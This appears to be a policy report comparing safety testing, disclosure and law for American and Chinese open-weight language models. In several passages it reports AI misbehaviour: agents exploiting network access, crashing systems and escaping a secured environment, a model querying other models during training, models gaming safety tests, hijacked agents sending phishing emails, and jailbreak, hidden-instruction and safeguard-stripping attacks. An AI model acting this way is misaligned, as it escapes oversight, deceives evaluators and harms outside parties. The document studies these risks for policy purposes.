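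The entry also doesn't show whether Meta did a test badly or did it well and kept it private. The Future of Life Institute defines the indicator by whether companies carry out systematic evaluations, but its evidence comes from what they publish. The institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The experts could reasonably mark Meta down for giving outsiders nothing to check, but the grade is not evidence that Llama 4's tests were poor.

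Meta's entry for 2026 is far longer because the institute's staff could use Meta's report about Muse Spark. They recorded a risk rating with reasons, the kinds of tests, the comparison models, and tests on a version trained to be helpful without refusing. Meta rose to fourth place in this edition, which replaced an open-weight model with a closed one. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Meta released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, so the better grade may not apply to either.

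### Why the rankings disagree

The two indices measure different kinds of work, and a company can do one without the other. OpenAI earned 1 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired o3's training data, and none of the 5 for describing what the data contains. It did better on risks, earning 3 of 5 points, and the safety index's experts thought its tests covered the widest range of dangers. OpenAI would therefore rank near the bottom on disclosing training data but near the top on testing for dangers such as weapons.

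IBM has the opposite strengths, although its perfect score on risks seems to contradict this. The five risk indicators ask whether a company:

- lists the risks it considered
- publishes its test results with the model
- lets outsiders repeat the tests
- names the outsiders who evaluated the model before release
- names those it hired to evaluate risks

None of the five points, as Wan and colleagues define them, requires the risks to include weapons or hacking. A developer could test only refusals, publish everything about those tests and earn all five. IBM is the only one of the 13 companies whose risk tests outsiders can reproduce. But its perfect score on risk disclosure, for Granite 3.3, does not conflict with the lack of dangerous-capability results in the cards for later Granite models.

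The transparency index's data scores are therefore the relevant ones for a bank that fears copyright claims, and the bank can ignore most of the safety index. The safety index's grade for risk assessment is more relevant to a government worried about biological weapons, but only for the model that the experts assessed. A combined ranking would suit neither, because good records on data could hide missing capability tests.

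### Testing behaviour instead of documents

A third kind of rating is based on models' responses to prompts rather than on developers' documents. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and versions of Meta's Llama 3. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. Some asked for antisemitic material, such as arguments that the Holocaust never happened. Others asked how to make explosives, how to get untraceable guns, or where to find a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops.

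ADL calculated a "guardrail score" from three rates. One is how often the model refused. Another is how often it showed signs of evasion, such as claiming that harmful content was "for educational purposes only". The last is how often it produced harmful content. Software found all three by searching the answers for typical words and phrases, and people reviewed some of the results. With *R* as the weight on refusal and *E* as the weight on avoiding evasion, the formula is

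score = *R* × refusal rate + *E* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *R* − *E*) × (1 − harmful rate).

The weights vary by prompt, with the most on refusal for the most dangerous requests.

| Model | Guardrail score, out of 100 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99 | Refused nearly everything; left out of most results |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 94 | Refused 82%; no harmful content |
| Phi-4 | 84 | Refused 63%, the most among the ranked open models |
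| GPT-5 (closed) | 75 | Refused 69%; harmful content in 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 57 | Lowest score and most evasion |

Llama 3.1 produced the least harmful content of the open models, at 5%, and Llama 3.3 never showed signs of evasion. The prompt about untraceable guns led to harmful content 68% of the time across the models, and the one about synagogues did so 44% of the time, though most of the addresses the models gave were wrong.

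The formula favours refusal even where a good answer would be better. Suppose refusal has half the weight and evasion a fifth. A model that refuses every prompt scores 100, while one that always corrects the false claim, without refusing, evading or writing anything harmful, scores 50. ADL recognises this problem and set gpt-oss-20b aside because of it. It also suggests that GPT-5 lost points partly because OpenAI trained it to give safe partial answers. Searching for words such as "weapon" or "racist" can also count a warning as harmful content.

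ADL also calls the work an exploratory case study and acknowledges that it used few prompts and an unrepresentative set of models. It does not report settings that can change a model's answers. In its conclusion, ADL still questions whether open models are suitable for anything beyond safety research and tool development. Ten prompts on a narrow group of subjects can't support that doubt, especially since the open Phi-4 scored higher than the closed GPT-5.

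ADL's result for Gemma 3 is still useful because Google described the model's policy violations as low without publishing a figure, and ADL found specific requests that the model handled badly. Google could respond by publishing its own prompts or its violation rate. The Phi-4 result is also a rare outside score for Microsoft, which neither index rates. But ADL's test, like other refusal tests, covers only the unmodified models and doesn't measure what they know about weapons.

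### What the raters say to their critics

The most serious objection to the two indices is that a company's score can mislead people about its individual models. Google's C+ for risk assessment is based largely on its documents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which include tests on weapons and hacking. Someone choosing Gemma 4 might be reassured by the grade, although Google published no such results for that model. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

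Wan and colleagues argue for rating companies because companies make the decisions that shape the technology, while most other AI measurements assess models. That is a good reason to have such an index, but rating companies doesn't help someone choose between Gemma and Granite.

A company can also describe a dangerous model in full detail, so disclosure doesn't show that a model is safe, and the transparency researchers never claimed it did. The stated aims of the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), were to ground debate in evidence and encourage developers to share more. There is some sign that the index does encourage disclosure. By 2025, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, and some did so for the first time because of the index. But the researchers also found that the effort a company puts into its report considerably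 affects its score. IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta all wrote reports, so participation alone can't explain the gaps between their scores, though IBM may have put more effort into its report.

A different problem with the safety index is that some of its indicators reflect the institute's own views. One gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another gives them credit for answering the institute's survey. A reader who disagrees with that call may reasonably discount part of the grade for information sharing, but this doesn't affect the dangerous-capability evidence, which is in another domain. More seriously, the institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. The experts on its panel also argue that self-governance is no longer enough to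 make AI safety credible and that outside verification is needed.

Both groups could make their ratings more useful for open-weight models without starting over. The safety index already has an indicator for whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, and its experts give credit for testing model versions that don't refuse requests. The institute could apply these two indicators to each major open-weight release and publish the result separately from the company's grade. OpenAI would then get credit for its work on gpt-oss, and Gemma would have its own result instead of being covered by Google's grade for Gemini.

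## How American documents compare with Chinese ones

The best American open-weight releases had better safety documents than Chinese releases, but the typical American release did not, although American officials often present American AI models as the safer choice. OpenAI trained gpt-oss as an attacker might and published the results, and Reflection published biology scores for Beam with human baselines. Outside reviewers found nothing comparable in the releases they examined from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. But Google published no dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4, and the main documents for IBM's Granite 4.2 and Arcee's Trinity Large contain none.

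### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek described the safety of its R1 model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. It tested R1 on harmful requests in many languages and under jailbreaks, and rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results improved when DeepSeek added the risk-control system from its own service, but people who download R1 don't get that system. DeepSeek also acknowledged that fine-tuning could undo the model's protections. DeepSeek's safety tests don't show how much R1 could help with a biological weapon once someone had removed its refusals.

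Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had published no safety framework by June 2026. The institute credits Alibaba, however, with disclosing misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers.

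The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared its own tests of GLM-5.2, a model made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), with the results Z.ai had published. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacked instructions or safeguards. Yet Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on the risk-management framework by Tse and colleagues, which explains how one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards for everyone else. Z.ai must therefore have known about the problem, although the framework is written for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following it.

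Moonshot's Kimi K3 had better outside checking before release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing bodies released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave the public an independent dangerous-capability result before the weights were due, whereas METR's statement about gpt-oss came eleven weeks after OpenAI released that model. Most of the credit belongs to the two governments. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published its own technical report with the weights.

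Chinese technical papers also contain some unflattering details. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes papers in which agents exploited network access that their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed the developer's own systems. Reflection similarly disclosed that Beam had begun to query other language models during training. Colville found no Chinese paper that disclosed, as OpenAI has, an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation's systems. Either Chinese agents have caused fewer such incidents or their developers have kept them private. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

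### Tests that stay out of the model card

Chinese developers do a good deal of testing that never appears in an English model card. Before a public launch, they must run a battery of tests and submit the results to regulators, as the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan explains in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* (2026). He says most of these tests concern political and social content. A company can therefore have extensive safety records that outsiders never see and that contain little about weapons.

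The Chinese government also influences what companies can publish. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said the list included only vulnerabilities that were already known. According to Colville, the list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. An American developer would not normally face this obstacle, so Chinese and American companies may have different reasons for not publishing the same information.

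In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state research institute, published evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), which translates and discusses CAICT's work, notes that most of the institute's reported results do not name the model. For example, one Chinese reasoning model produced far more harmful content under attack, but buyers cannot tell which model it was and avoid it.

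CAICT has also changed what it tests. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) reported that CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity, and that later updates covered less. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, later found that he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models and corrected his account. His mistake shows that even a specialist who reads Chinese can easily assume tests don't exist because he hasn't come across them.

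Other Chinese research is closer to what Western institutes publish. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* found the laboratory's concerns and results similar to those of Western researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which launched in February 2025. This work weakens the claim that China ignores AI safety. It doesn't excuse a developer that releases weights without safety results for that model, just as Ai2's research doesn't make up for what Google's Gemma card omits.

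### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index graded three Chinese developers. It did not rate Moonshot.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |

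All three Chinese companies failed the risk assessment column, which matters most here because it covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review. But Alibaba and Z.ai scored higher than Meta on current harms, which includes how models behave on public safety tests, and higher than the American company xAI overall. DeepSeek fell from a D in the previous edition.

In that earlier edition, reviewers told the Future of Life Institute that China's binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents gave its companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators. By summer, the institute attributed much of the Chinese companies' ratings to regulation rather than to their own safety leadership. Whether a safeguard comes from conviction or legal duty matters little to the public, but it matters a lot for predicting what a company will disclose about a risk that regulators haven't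 covered.

### What American government tests found

CAISI's evaluations show Chinese models catching up in hacking ability while their safeguards remain uneven. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year. It reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 (CAISI, 2026) and later tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

| Model | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
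| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on V3.1 | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall, similar to GPT-5.2 from six months earlier | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
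| Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack; the best US models reached 28.5 | Did not prevent attempts at hacking tasks |

The main weakness of these tests for judging open-weight models is the choice of comparison. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the bare weights on its own servers and compared them with closed American models whose extra filters were switched on. That comparison is fair for a customer choosing between the two products, but it does little to show whether American developers train open-weight models more carefully, because a downloaded American model would lose those filters too.

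Critics also question the estimates of how far China is behind. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder notes that CAISI's estimates showed a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's showed a fairly constant one, and it suspects CAISI of a political agenda. But CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. The two governments estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark and called the assessment preliminary.

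Test results have also been delayed. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Tests of behaviour may become less reliable as Chinese models get better at recognising them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose within months from almost nothing to near American levels.

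### Comparing like with like

Google and Alibaba are both large companies that publish open-weight models and have the money to test them. Google has the advantage of a safety framework with thresholds, which Alibaba lacks, but someone who downloads Gemma 4 can't tell from Google's documents what the framework achieved. Meta disclosed more about the small Muse Glimmer by publishing its biology scores beside those of a Qwen model.

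The American lead is clearer among younger companies, since Reflection and Thinking Machines both tested for dangerous capabilities and Reflection published scores. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, so lack of money doesn't explain why it reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. But the lead doesn't extend to every American startup, as Arcee's report shows.

American documents show little lead on durable safeguards. Casper and colleagues looked for tamper-resistant training in ten model documents and found none, and half of those documents came from developers outside the United States.

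A rare test comparing open models gives no sign that American models behave more safely as a group. For Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company Superagent ran standard tests of refusals, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, data leaks and factual accuracy. It then had an AI agent invent new attacks and read the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their answers. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

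| Model | Standard tests | Adaptive attacks | Successful hidden-instruction attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 9 of 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 11 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 5 of 12 |

Nvidia trained Ultra to resist hidden instructions, and the model scored 99.4 on the standard tests of this skill, but it then failed against nearly every new attack. The samples are tiny, and the agent chose different attacks for each model, so the ranking of the three models could easily change. A cloud company commissioned the study and used it to argue for adding a protective layer. The results are still a reason not to rely on one good score, whichever country the model comes from.

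### The wider study of open-weight governance

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed developers' own practices and the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain. It found "significant disparities in safety practices across developers and jurisdictions" and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. The report dates from July 2025 and was posted to a research archive in February 2026.

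Özcan and colleagues argue that one company can restrict a model for safety reasons while another publishes a similar one with few limits. Their main example compares Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic treated as a possible weapons risk, with the open DeepSeek R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. The example only partly supports their argument, because a general score doesn't show that R1 was equally good at biology. They also criticise Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, so the differences they describe are not only between American and Chinese companies.

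The study is better evidence of the lack of common rules than of who documents models best today. Its account of company practices relies partly on a 2024 assessment, and it was finished before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It recommends releasing models in tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and access only for verified researchers when releasing the weights publicly would be too dangerous. Thinking Machines later proposed something similar.

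### Safety as a selling point

When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report that Chinese models were spreading through American businesses, and called for the country to "Build the American Alternative" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

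Good evidence supports the warning. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated office. What happened to Z.ai's vulnerability list suggests that American companies are also freer to publish bad news.

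But the evidence goes out of date quickly. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted CAISI's new attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as closed American models. The DeepSeek figure describes an older model from a different company. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that someone can strip a Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, but people have done the same to gpt-oss.

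### A reason for lighter rules

Others cite China's progress to argue against strict safety rules in America. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "every month counts". If an authoritarian government might otherwise control the most powerful AI, a rule that delays American developers by several months could do more harm than it prevents.

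For open-weight models, the argument is more convincing when it is about customers. A company that builds its product on Kimi in July may not switch to a safer American model in September. Roughly 70% of modified models on Hugging Face are now based on a Chinese model, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

Safety testing need not take that long. OpenAI's final delay of gpt-oss, partly for extra tests, lasted about three weeks and did not drive users away. CAISI found that people downloaded gpt-oss more than 20 times as often in its first month as they did Kimi K2 Thinking in its first month, though OpenAI's fame and the smaller size of its models probably helped.

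Even a longer delay might shrink America's lead by less than Sacks implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American labs held back new models for six more months of testing, Chinese labs would also wait longer to learn from them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power is large compared with the cost of safety rules.

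Both estimates could be wrong. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian identifies a deeper problem with the argument for lighter rules. Its supporters rarely say how large a lead would be enough, so they can use the same argument whether China is three months or three years behind.

### The Chinese baseline

American developers also use Chinese models as the baseline when they argue that a release adds little risk. This argument is soundest when it concerns a specific danger, such as biological risk. In Meta's biology tests, for example, Kimi K3 had nearly the same average score as the first Muse Spark.

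However, the baseline can rise quickly. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, reached step 11 on average in the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used. A month later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An American model that reached step 16 would have been a large advance over the baseline in June but no advance by late July, even though it would have been just as dangerous. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

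Citing Chinese models to justify an American release could also be circular. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, often by collecting their answers through fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese labs dispute such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. If the committee is right, a capability that one American company kept behind safeguards could reappear in a Chinese open-weight model, which another American company could then cite as its reason for releasing the same capability.

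Poor Chinese documentation makes the baseline for marginal risk harder to check. Z.ai had reported no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so an American developer that wanted a comparison had to test the model itself or rely on a government's results. Reflection and Meta did such tests for biology. American developers can more easily claim a small marginal risk without evidence when Chinese companies publish less.

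## What policy and law required of open-weight releasers

American developers published almost all of the safety information described so far voluntarily. No federal law required them to test an open-weight model or document its risks. California had the only state law on frontier AI safety in force during 2025 and 2026. It probably covered few or none of the American open-weight releases, because it applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computation. European rules covered more of these releases, but mostly required documents for regulators and business customers.

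### The AI Action Plan

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order with reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues reviewed American policy that July and found voluntary federal guidelines but no enforceable rules for open-weight models.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues in its section on open models that startups can use them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and that academics need them for rigorous experiments. It also says that American models becoming global standards would have "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was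 benefiting from American knowledge.

The section recommends five actions, all for the government:

- improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can avoid long contracts with large cloud companies
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme
- build a lasting organisation to run that programme
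- publish a new national plan for AI research
- bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models

None of these concerns safety, and the White House doesn't ask developers in this section to test a model or publish a model card. It leaves the release decision "fundamentally up to the developer". In a separate section, it says it wants the government to lead the testing of frontier models for national-security risks.

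The plan requires little of developers, partly because it is a list of tasks for federal agencies. But elsewhere in the plan, the White House attached conditions to federal support. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules before funding projects there, and to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". It could also have offered public computing time to startups that agreed to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests.

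### Three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill from the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) regulates general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which it calls frontier models. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

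New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopted the same thresholds. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
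| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. The report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report.

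Legislators define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

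The deadline matters most for open weights. It bars a large developer from publishing a frontier model's weights and then waiting several weeks to release a summary of its risk results, by which time nobody could act on them.

The laws still let developers decide which tests to run, so a developer could leave out adversarial fine-tuning. It can also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. No test result would automatically forbid a release. However, a large developer has to follow its own safety framework for its frontier models or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. If it promised in that framework to fine-tune such a model as an attacker would before publishing the weights, the promise would become enforceable. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer.

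Smaller companies have much lighter duties. A startup with revenue of $400 million that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish only the basic report, with no risk results. In California and New York, only large developers face civil penalties for missing reports, as they would have under an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill.

### How the laws treat open weights

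None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, and the Illinois law also excludes sharing one mainly for research. A developer might call a public release a research preview to avoid the reporting duty, but that label would be hard to defend if any business could build a product on the weights.

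The definition of catastrophic risk also affects the marginal-risk argument, because it excludes information available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount a pathogen protocol that is already in a textbook, but not one merely because Kimi K3 would provide it. This test is stricter than the comparisons with existing open models that OpenAI and Reflection used. A developer could still use such a comparison when deciding whether to release, because the laws do not set a level of risk at which it must stop.

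Reporting incidents is harder for developers of open models, who may learn of a serious misuse from the news and not know how someone had changed the model. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed this when she signed the original RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes agreed wording that would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated person had modified the model. The amended act's reporting section doesn't repeat that wording, though a developer could presumably still say what it doesn't know.

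A company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because California and New York apply the term to a person who has used the required computing power, and light fine-tuning uses little. A startup could therefore build on a very large Chinese base model without having to publish anything under these laws.

### Which American releases the laws reach

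Coverage depends on a total that developers rarely publish, but outsiders can estimate it. For most language models,

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to adjust the weights. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, that comes to 6 × 55 billion active parameters × 20 trillion tokens, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold. The estimate for gpt-oss instead uses the chip-hours OpenAI published and assumes that each H100 chip ran at 40% of its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

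| Model | Published figures | Estimated operations | Share of the state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 32 billion parameters, all counted as active; 22 trillion tokens | At most 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| Beam | 23 billion active parameters, 23.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million chip-hours | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
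| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1% |

The token-based estimates leave out most post-training, which the laws count. But to reach the threshold, Nvidia would have had to use fourteen times as much computing on the rest of Ultra's training as on pre-training. In any case, gpt-oss, Granite 4.0 and Olmo 3 came out before California's law took effect.

Training compute for Muse Spark Open, Inkling and Gemma 4 31B cannot be estimated in the same way without token counts, but the formula can be used to calculate how many tokens pre-training alone would have needed to reach 10²⁶ operations. Meta and Thinking Machines would each have needed about 400 trillion tokens, and Google about 540 trillion, many times the amounts in the table. Extensive reinforcement learning could close some of the gap, though probably not most of it. Arcee would have needed 42 trillion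 tokens for Trinity Large even if all 400 billion parameters had been active.

Amazon's Ergo is the hardest model to place above or below the threshold. The launch report gives 1.1 trillion parameters but not how many are active or how many tokens the model was trained on. If every parameter is active, training on 15 trillion tokens would have been enough to cross the threshold. If only a small fraction are active, as in most recent large models, Ergo is probably well below it.

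SB 53's reporting duty applies to each model separately, which is partly why one company may have to produce different documents for different products. Google and OpenAI are probably large frontier developers because of their closed models, but the law doesn't require Google to publish risk results for Gemma 4 if that model is below the threshold. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models.

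### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required technical documentation for regulators, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Constantin reports that genuinely open-source models are exempt from part of this. The exemption covers the technical documentation and the information for businesses, so even an exempt developer has to publish the training summary, as Google did for Gemma 4.

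Published weights and architecture already give customers much of what the missing documents would contain, so the exemption is reasonable for most models. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which are powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale, because being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous and its developer can't recall it. These models must meet all the requirements whatever their licence, and fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover, according to TechCentral.ie. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds.

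The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. All five models in the table fall below that level, though Ultra reaches two-thirds of it before post-training. Muse Spark Open and Inkling would each cross it if trained on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as Nvidia used for Ultra. The Act could plausibly cover either model, so European law is more likely than California's to have required safety testing of an American open-weight release. The public may learn little from that testing, because the results go mainly to regulators.

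The EU also published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. Özcan and colleagues note that it covers both open and closed models and that it emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to downstream users, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Nvidia was not, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

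### Federal pressure and the White House accord

In December 2025, eight days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, but an executive order alone doesn't repeal a state law.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. The reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves, not what they publish about a model. All of these companies except Anthropic had released open-weight models in the previous two years, but IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and the open-weight startups did not sign.

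### Whether the rules burden open models

Zuckerberg wants the United States to remove hurdles for American open models, and the White House complains more broadly about burdensome state rules. That complaint has some merit. A developer can't monitor copies of its model, but once it learns enough about a catastrophe involving one, it may have to report it within 72 hours. Three state laws with different deadlines may also be costly for a small legal team to follow.

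Most open-weight developers have no obligations under the three states' laws. California legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the thresholds exempt those companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, which weakens the objection that every state has its own rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer, American or foreign, whose frontier models are accessible to users in the three states. On paper, they would cover a large enough Chinese model, though collecting a penalty from its developer could be difficult.

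The complaint could become stronger as models grow. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If open-weight models are among them, their developers will face duties they do not currently have.

The thresholds may also miss dangerous models. Gemma 4 31B scored within five points of the first Muse Spark on average in Meta's biology and chemistry tests, but it is probably too small to have crossed the computing threshold. In SB 53, California legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.
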